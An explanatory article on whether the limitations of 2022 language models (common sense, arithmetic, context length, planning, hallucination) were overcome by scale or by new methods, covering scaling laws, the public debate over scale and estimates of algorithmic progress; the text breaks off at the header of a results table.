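# Limitations of 2022 language models: which fell to scale and which needed new methods

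## Language models in 2022 and the claims made about their limits

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By 2022 the largest models could draft news articles, translate and answer trivia questions without training specific to those tasks. They also misjudged everyday situations, got long sums wrong and stated invented facts as fluently as true ones. Some observers expected these failures to disappear as developers built larger models and improved the engineering around them. Others took them as evidence that the approach had limits that only a different kind of system would overcome.

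### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, and anything outside it has no effect on the prediction.

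A neural network does the computation through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set most of these numbers during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. They start from random values, run the network over a huge body of text, and after each batch shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the tokens that came next. This process lowers the loss, which is the average over all tokens of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The value of −ln *p* is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 1.39 when *p* is one quarter, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss does not directly measure whether a statement is true or an argument is sound, so facts and reasoning affect it only to the extent that they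 help predict text.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Researchers test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. Benchmark scores can be misleading because a model that learns from internet text may have already been trained on the questions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) searched their training text for benchmark questions and found 132 puzzles from a well-known test of common sense, which a software bug had left in place. Accuracy on the test's other puzzles was only 2.6% lower, and for most other benchmarks the overlap made almost no difference.

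### The models of the time

GPT-3 was the reference point for nearly every argument about language models in 2022. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Researchers had previously retrained a model on thousands of examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead put an instruction and a few worked examples into the text and let the model continue it. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% after seeing examples, which matched or beat the best specially trained systems that worked from memory. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, down to 125 million parameters, and on most tasks accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size.

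The same paper also describes GPT-3's weaknesses. The model's longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and contained contradictions. GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether one sentence implied another, or whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Some errors were easy to miss. When correcting the grammar of a sentence about renting a house cheaply in St. Louis, for example, the model dropped the word "cheap".

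Larger and better-trained models followed. In March 2022 DeepMind described Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and in April Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion. OpenAI had begun to offer versions of GPT-3 trained with instruction tuning, which is further training on example answers and human ratings so that a model follows requests. According to Communications of the ACM, people score the model's responses to many sample queries, and developers train a second network to predict those scores, then adjust the first network so that its answers get higher predicted scores. An untuned model might continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet, whereas a tuned model usually answered.

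### What scaling laws predict

Developers kept building larger models because one benefit of size was predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls as a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. For parameters, the loss is *L* = *k*·*N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and *k* and α are constants fitted to the measurements. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and some of the lines extended over more than seven orders of magnitude.

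The exponents are small. If α is 0.05, for instance, doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), a cut of about 3%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%. Steadily reducing the loss therefore requires enormous growth in resources, and developers have to decide how to divide them. Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models on modest amounts of data and stopping early.

DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) overturned that advice. The researchers trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted the loss to the formula *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β. Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. If either *N* or *D* stays fixed, its term stops shrinking and limits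 how far the loss can fall. The best use of a given amount of compute is to double the data whenever the model doubles in size, a rule that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums up as about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested this result with Chinchilla, which was trained with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher (280 billion parameters), GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on a wide range of tasks, and reached 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Parameter count alone had therefore been a poor guide to quality, and critics who judged scaling by the largest models of 2021 were judging models trained on too little data for their size.

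Scaling laws predict a language model's average prediction error, or loss, but not how well it will perform a particular task. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that the loss falls smoothly while accuracy on a specific task can stay flat and then jump. This is partly because the digits that answer sums are a tiny share of all the tokens on the internet, so a model can get every sum wrong and still have an excellent loss. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that models should learn many facts before they learn to reason well, because memorizing facts lowers the loss a great deal, while sound reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next token.

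Later work softened the claim about jumps in accuracy. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) re-examined four tasks on which accuracy had seemed to leap. The original graphs had very few points, sometimes five models across many orders of magnitude. With many more models, the curves were smooth S-shapes, and researchers could often forecast the steep part from models that scored only slightly above chance. This method doesn't help with a skill on which every existing model scores at chance, as was the case for several of the disputed abilities in 2022. There is no settled theory to use instead, since it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law at all, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

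### The dispute over scale

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), opened the year's argument with the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* on 10 March 2022. Marcus argued that scale had improved measures of word prediction, which is different from comprehension. Marcus also compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the decades-long trend in computer chips, as observations that might stop holding at any time. DeepMind's results already showed larger models gaining little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. One of the essay's examples came from tests of GPT-3 by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The prompt described a thirsty person with a cold pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead."

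Marcus proposed symbol manipulation as the remedy, the kind of rule-following that ordinary software uses. A program given the rule *x* = *y* + 2 computes the right *x* for any *y*, including values it has never processed, but a neural network trained on examples is not guaranteed to be right when its inputs stop resembling those examples. Marcus therefore wanted to combine the two approaches. As evidence, he cited a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, whose levels are new in every game, where a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entry by three to one. This evidence was indirect because the losing entries were game-playing systems, not language models.

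Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind, took the opposite side on 14 May. DeepMind had just presented Gato, a single network that could caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, and a columnist at The Next Web had dismissed it as no step toward general intelligence. De Freitas replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same thread, he listed the scaling challenges that remained, including making models bigger, safer, more efficient and able to handle more kinds of data. He also listed "smarter memory", which he said would come from research on new network designs. He considered only "philosophy about symbols" unnecessary, arguing that large networks could learn to create and use symbols by themselves.

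In a post for GPT-3's second anniversary that same spring, Gwern defended the scaling hypothesis, the view that general abilities emerge from training simple networks at ever larger scale. Gwern's evidence was that the scaling curves had not bent and new abilities kept appearing. Gwern also noted that sceptics had called GPT-3 a waste of computing power for small gains in 2020, but by 2022 many called the gains obvious and "just 'engineering'". Against arguments from single failures, like the one with the juice, Gwern held that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", since another prompt may succeed where one failed. This is a fair warning against hasty conclusions, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always suppose that a better prompt exists. Like de Freitas, Gwern expected gains from more than size, including from "inner-monologue"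 techniques, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

Gwern complained that scaling was still a minority view among researchers, and a survey from the same weeks supports him. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked active NLP researchers whether existing techniques, scaled up with any resources available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, though respondents had guessed that 47% would, the survey's widest gap between predicted and actual agreement. About half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. The 327 responses counted came from about 5% of eligible researchers, and Americans were heavily overrepresented, but that kind of bias could hardly have hidden a majority in favor of scaling.

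The most detailed alternative came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the founders of deep learning. He had sketched it in February in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which started from the observation that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of examples or trials. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reported his 17 May response to the debate over Gato, in which he listed missing concepts, including reasoning and planning, and concluded, "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how."

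The full proposal appeared in June as a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change. Wollowski (2024), in a lecture on the paper, sets out how such a system would plan:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, *s*[0].
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, *a*[0] to *a*[*T*].
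3. The world model computes the consequences one step at a time, *s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
4. A cost module assigns each predicted state a number for how undesirable it is, and the system adds these up.
5. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total, carries out its first action, and the cycle starts again.

A language model that answers directly performs no such search and uses the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. In September LeCun told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that scaling was "necessary, but not sufficient", and that a system able to plan must work out some of its values by minimizing a cost function while it runs. Like de Freitas, LeCun did not favor Marcus's remedy, and he hoped to get reasoning without explicit symbols. In an August essay, *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun also objected that training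 on words alone can never lead to a human level of understanding. LeCun has kept to this general position since. In January 2026 NYU (2026) relayed a New York Times interview in which he warned that the industry's emphasis on language models was heading for a "dead end".

LeCun and de Freitas disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Both thought capable systems would be very large, and both wanted research on new designs. They differed on whether the remaining work would refine the existing recipe or replace its principles, and the answer depends partly on how broadly one defines "scale". Two years earlier, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had taken a middle view. They observed that pretraining weights every token equally, whether or not it matters, and wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They suggested learning the training goal from people, using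 reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding images.

Marcus returned to the subject later in 2022 and named three ways scaling might end: too little data, too little computing power, or important tasks that do not improve with size. The third was the easiest to test, and Marcus cited a study of implied meaning as an example. In it, a model had to recognize that "I wore gloves", in reply to a question about leaving fingerprints, means no. The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made at best a negligible difference.

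### The disputed limits

The arguments above ranged over intelligence in general, but they drew on a handful of concrete failures:

- Common sense: GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a refrigerator.
- Context length: GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, so the rest of a longer document had no influence on its answer.
- Arithmetic: models added numbers of two or three digits and mostly failed on longer ones.
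- Planning: asked for the moves that would rearrange a stack of blocks, models wrote plausible plans that broke the rules or missed the goal.
- Self-verification, a model's checking of its own answer without outside feedback: models contradicted themselves within a passage and left the contradiction standing.
- Hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact: an OpenAI system credited "some experts" with the belief that eating a sock helps the brain after meditation.

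## What counts as scale, engineering or a new method

Whether scale removed any of these failures depends on what counts as scale, and the word covers more now than it did in 2022. After GPT-3 it mostly meant the number of parameters. Chinchilla turned attention to total computation and the amount of training text. Developers then talked of scaling data quality by filtering web pages and paying experts to write examples. Later they applied the word to reinforcement learning and to the computation a model uses while answering a question. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of DeepMind cover only the first two senses.

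According to *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling the later stages of training on a smaller model. OpenAI therefore scaled down in the 2022 sense of the word but up in the newer sense. If "scale" can mean either, no result could count against the forecast that scale would be enough, so a fair test of the 2022 forecasts has to use the older, narrower sense.

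### Definitions and a test

- Scale: more parameters, more data or more pretraining compute, with the training objective and the way of answering unchanged.
- Engineering: a change that makes the same kind of computation cheaper or larger but leaves the training task alone. An example is FlashAttention, which gets the same result from a chip with less traffic to memory.
- New method: a change in the training signal, in the training objective or in the procedure by which a model produces an answer.

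Instruction tuning counts as a new method here because human ratings supply a signal that web text does not. Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, also counts, even when the model's parameters don't change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes improving results with extra computation at answering time from improving them with larger training runs and datasets.

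Changes to network design are harder to classify. The Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, replaced older networks such as the LSTM, which processed text one token at a time. It counts as engineering because it did not change the training objective, though few people would call it ordinary engineering. This classification does not affect any verdict on the failures of the language models in the 2022 dispute, because they already used the Transformer.

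Suppose that a test score *P* depends on scale *s* and method *m*. An older model has scale *s*₀ and method *m*₀, and a newer one has *s*₁ and *m*₁. The gain from the old model to the new one then splits into three parts:

- Scale effect: *P*(*s*₁, *m*₀) − *P*(*s*₀, *m*₀)
- Method effect: *P*(*s*₀, *m*₁) − *P*(*s*₀, *m*₀)
- Interaction: whatever remains of the gain, which appears only when scale and the new method come together

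Some invented scores show how this works:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 15 |
| Large model | 20 | 60 |

The total gain is 60 − 10 = 50 points. Scale alone adds 10 points and the method alone adds 5, so the other 35 come from the interaction between them.

When scale and a new method interact strongly, two careful observers can reach opposite conclusions about which one caused a gain. One sees the new method add 40 points to the large model and credits the method with 80% of the 50-point gain. The other sees scale add 45 points when the new method is already in use and credits scale with 90%. Both have counted the same 35 points, which appear only when scale and the method are combined.

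The split also depends on the unit. Researchers often convert a percentage into log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. The interaction makes up 70% of the gain if the four scores are measured in percentages, but 51% if they are converted to log-odds. A smaller interaction might disappear after the conversion.

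Engineering works by increasing *s*. If a change makes each unit of computation twice as effective, a developer can use the same budget to reach a scale that used to cost twice as much.

Developers usually publish only two of the four scores, the old model with the old method and the new model with the new one. They typically change a model's size, data and training methods together, and they seldom disclose the size. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), notes that we cannot tell from released models what GPT-4 would have become if OpenAI had scaled it up tenfold with the techniques of the time. The score for a small model with a new method is easier to get, because outsiders can retrain small models whose parameters are public. Chain of thought is easier still to test, since anyone can prompt models of several sizes with and without it and get all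 four scores.

Occasionally a laboratory comes close to holding size fixed. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, the differences between GPT-4o and its successors came from later training and from the way they answered. Because GPT-4o was already large, this comparison corresponds to the 40 points in the example, which are the method effect plus the interaction. It does not show what the same training would have done for a small model.

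### Cases that strain the definitions

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but used fewer parameters and more data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommends scaling both equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for runs of every length. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

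Chinchilla counts as engineering because total compute, the training objective and the way of answering stayed the same, but its value depended on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. They estimate that by the compute levels of 2023, switching to the Chinchilla rule was worth as much as 3.7 times more compute.

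Better-chosen data is harder to classify. A developer who filters web pages keeps the same objective and gets a given skill with less computation, so filtering is a kind of engineering. Commissioning worked solutions from experts, or training on text generated by a stronger model, adds examples that the web scarcely contains. This changes the training signal, so it counts as a new method. The boundary is a matter of degree, but it matters a lot if Beren Millidge is right that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as he argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In an older example from Ho, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

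Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran the kind of grid experiment the test calls for, but varied data instead of scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), they paired seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations from scratch and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. A formula that added a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact.

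In Patel and Han's compute figures, the gains from the two improvements would multiply to about 44 if they were independent. But the joint gain they measured, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years, so the two improvements seem to overlap a good deal. The experiment was also very small, with at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run, roughly 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3's training needed. It left out expert-written and machine-generated text, the kinds of data that most resemble a new method.

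In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model tries problems many times and earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer right. This method is hard to classify for a different reason, because developers can scale it up too. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), this stage took 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At that share it is plainly a new method, but when a laboratory uses far more compute for it, the gain starts to look like a result of scale.

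The answer depends on the starting point. Compared with the models of 2022, the reward signal is new and more pretraining would not have supplied it, so the gain belongs to the method and the interaction. Compared with the first reasoning models, which developers had already trained in this way to write long chains of thought, more reinforcement learning is more of the same, with its own scaling curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that a curve fitted to the early stages of one 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the final result. Methods also levelled off at different ceilings, so one that led on a small budget could fall behind on a large one. Because the dispute concerned the models of 2022, their recipe is the right baseline. The gain would count as scale if "scale" meant more compute spent in any way, but predicting that scale in that sense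 would be enough is a much weaker forecast.

Pretraining still affects how well reinforcement learning works. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, and the larger ones generally learned more from the same compute. The advantage weakened at the largest sizes, where the model with 32 billion parameters at first led the one with 72 billion because it could take more training steps with the same compute. Millidge suggests that reinforcement learning succeeded only once pretrained models could already solve some problems unaided, because a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward to learn from.

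### Attempts to measure the shares

To compare improvements across the whole field, researchers need a common unit, and most use training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as follows:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and record its score, *p*.
2. Apply the technique and record the new score, *p**.
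3. Estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach *p**.
4. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

Estimates based on published results suggest that most techniques developers add after pretraining improve performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Chain of thought was equivalent to over 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks. Using a second model to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions was equivalent to over 26 times on a mathematics benchmark, though answering took about 200 times as much compute. Retraining a model for a technique typically took less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it.

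A single multiplier may not show how narrow a gain is. Instruction tuning improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated each gain at the model size used in the original paper. They noted that chain of thought usually helps larger models more but did not try to measure this, so each multiplier combines the method's effect with any interaction between method and scale at that size. The conversion also does not work for a failure that more pretraining would never fix, because then no *C*′ exists. Critics claimed that several of the failures in 2022 were of this kind.

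*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for pretraining. It takes DeepMind's formula for the loss, lets the contribution of each parameter and training token grow exponentially over time, and fits the result to over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. If one extends that trend from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute made up slightly under two thirds of the combined growth. The estimate excludes gains made after pretraining, such as those from instruction tuning, chain of thought or reinforcement learning.

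Later estimates use other kinds of evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merged 38 benchmarks into a single score, used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) took the fall in the price of using open models and subtracted the fall in hardware prices, so it measures the cost of running models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability. Ho's 2026 essay gives a personal best guess that includes post-training.

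| Source | Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× (range 1.5–64×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of capability | 60× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10× (range 2–50×) |
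| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.6× |

The estimates differ partly because the rows measure different things. The higher figures are also hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. Ho observes that DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10 times a year would make it about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude in October 2026.

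The strongest numbers in favor of scale come from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It modeled each one's log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, as the sum of terms for training compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. The best models' compute had grown almost 5,000-fold, while the gain from algorithms shared across the field was equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute.

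Mertens and colleagues included no interaction term, so any gain that needed both size and a new technique counted toward one of the other terms. They also calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. Their best model in the last period was GPT-4.5. The next top model, GPT-5, broke the pattern by scoring higher with less training compute, at 2.65 against 2.09 on the combined scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

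### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Compute and algorithms do not vary independently. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after small tests show how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, a statistical fit will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for how fast the loss falls with data, at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is divided by β, it could be about nine times too high. Ho has called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but Whitfill offers it as a first pass, and the bias would run the other way if the laboratories with the best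 algorithms also used the most data.

Another objection is that many improvements help more at larger scale. To test this, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small models at two sizes. The techniques they expected to help at any size had a combined effect equivalent to up to 3.5 times the compute. The techniques they expected to help only at scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. A researcher who tried these only on small models would have discarded them, which is a reason for caution about dismissing methods that failed on the models of 2022.

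Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much compute each had saved. Together the improvements were worth 7.9 times the compute of an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times found by multiplying the separate gains. Their scaling experiments suggested that the rest of the gain came from the Transformer itself, whose advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. When they projected these curves to 2023 compute levels, the move to the Transformer and Chinchilla's reallocation explained 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

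Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue after invention has stopped. A developer who adopts the Transformer once and then only adds compute will appear to improve its algorithms every year relative to an LSTM. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year measured against an LSTM and not at all against an ordinary Transformer. Their experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ operations, but their conclusions concern models trained with more than 10²², so small errors in the fitted exponents would change the exact multipliers. The qualitative point depends only on the Transformer's advantage growing with size, which they observed directly.

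In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, warns against counting gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, fall to 40% after buying more chips because the larger system is harder to coordinate, and return to 60% with better software. If it records the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

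Forecasters often treat compute and algorithms as interchangeable anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that this requires better algorithms to multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Assuming this rules out part of the interaction in the invented example in advance. Whitfill's remedy is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Doing so across the whole field would be very expensive, but testing a single failure takes only one task, models of several sizes, and two ways of training or prompting them.

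## Common-sense questions

Weak common sense is the best candidate for a limitation that scale removed, and the one on which researchers came closest to varying only model size. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, define common sense as the implicit knowledge of everyday situations that people share. For example, people know that a car is heavier than an apple and that an egg takes less time to cook than a cake takes to bake.

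Knowing such facts is different from reasoning with several of them at once. In June 2022 Davis and Marcus tested a newer GPT-3 on both in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. When a party guest stirred lemonade with a cookie, the model continued that the cookie fell apart and made the drink grainy, which takes only knowledge of cookies and liquids. Another prompt described a photograph of several painters, among them Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was taken in 1928 or later, but no such photograph can exist, and both dates were already in the text. A larger model trained on more text should learn more facts, but it is less clear that it should get better at combining them.

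### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's retest

In January 2020 Marcus published prompts that GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3, had completed badly. That August he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review, including the fatal glass of juice. The blogger Scott Alexander ran 15 of these prompts through the newest GPT-3 in June 2022, after betting a reader that image generators would soon outgrow their mistakes. He reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, whose subtitle was "AI Size Solves Flubs". Some of the changes were striking:

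| Prompt | Earlier completion | June 2022 completion |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies | Three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies | 4 |
| Someone who grew up in Mykonos speaks fluent... | Creole | Greek |
| A teaspoon of grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| A dining table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
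| A lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, and prepares an excuse |

The new version passed five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one graded. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including half a point for the one about a lawyer. He also tried a similar question alongside each prompt, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data, and found no sign that it had.

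Some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompts. The model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and Alexander pointed out that an American who mentions being fluent in a language rarely means English. When he rewrote the prompt as a statement about a person's likely first language, the model wrote "English". It also gave the wrong location for keys left in a pub until he rephrased the problem as a question and answer. In both cases the model had the relevant knowledge, but the original prompt did not elicit it. Instruction tuning can fix this kind of failure without making a model larger.

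Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had rerun only the prompts that had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. A rerun can also turn a failure into a success by luck. In the extreme case where a model passes every prompt 45% of the time, rerunning six of its failures would yield four or more passes about one time in four, even if the model had not improved.

They therefore reran their whole 2020 set, about 80 examples, on the current version. Successes rose from 45% to 50%, and outright failures fell from 45% to 40%. The rise in successes is smaller than its standard error of about seven points. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs remained on a log after two of six left and three joined, the 2020 model correctly wrote "seven", but the 2022 model wrote "5".

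This rerun has weaknesses too. Davis and Marcus had designed the questions to be hard and had dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly, so 45% does not estimate how often the model failed in ordinary use. They also graded strictly, failing an answer that suggested asking the waiter for a spoon but added that a fork or straw might do for the soup. They agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly kept to the subject. Together, the retest and the rerun suggest a real but modest improvement, much of it in coherence.

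### What separated the two versions of GPT-3

Davis and Marcus tested text-davinci-002, and Alexander almost certainly used the same model. It differed from the original GPT-3 in at least two ways unrelated to size. First, OpenAI had tuned it on answers that people wrote and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* cites OpenAI's index of its models to show that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, this tuning used human feedback but not reinforcement learning. Second, the model descended from code-davinci-002, which was trained on computer code as well as text, according to OpenAI's description as reported in *GPT is something really wide*.

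OpenAI did not announce a larger network. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) lists GPT-3.5, the series that included text-davinci-002, at 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. If that is right, parameter count cannot explain the improvement on the six GPT-3 prompts, and the score of 4.5 out of 6 does not support a post titled "AI Size Solves Flubs". The remaining explanations are instruction tuning, which is a new method, and training on code, a change of data that may also have helped.

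The GPT-2 prompts are more favorable to Alexander, but his retest again mixed size with method, because the newer model was both far larger than GPT-2 and tuned. The original GPT-3 is better evidence. OpenAI had trained it in much the same way as GPT-2 but with more than 100 times the parameters and much more text, so its gains came mostly from scale. It had already solved many of the problems on Marcus's first list. Marcus, a critic of scale, accepted this in his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he called GPT-3 "genuinely better than GPT-2." He doubted whether the tuned version, which used a new method, improved on GPT-3.

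### Comparisons in which only size varied

DeepMind's Gopher family provides a cleaner test. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, trained six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters on the same collection of text, for 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues gave all six models four multiple-choice tests:

- HellaSwag: choose the right ending for a short scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog.
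- WinoGrande: decide which of two things a sentence refers to, such as whether a traveler got lost when the GPS or the map "got turned off".
- Social IQa: choose how a person would feel or act, for example after forgetting the food for a camping trip.
- PIQA: choose the better of two ways to do a household task, such as making Halloween lanterns.

The researchers scored the answer options instead of having the models write answers. For each option *y* after a question *x*, they computed the average log-probability per token, (1/|*y*|) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₀…*y*ᵢ₋₁), and took the option with the highest value as the model's choice. They then repeated the test without the question. If a model still chose correctly, something in the wording of the options must have revealed the answer.

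| Test | Chance | Question and options, smallest to largest model | Options only, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
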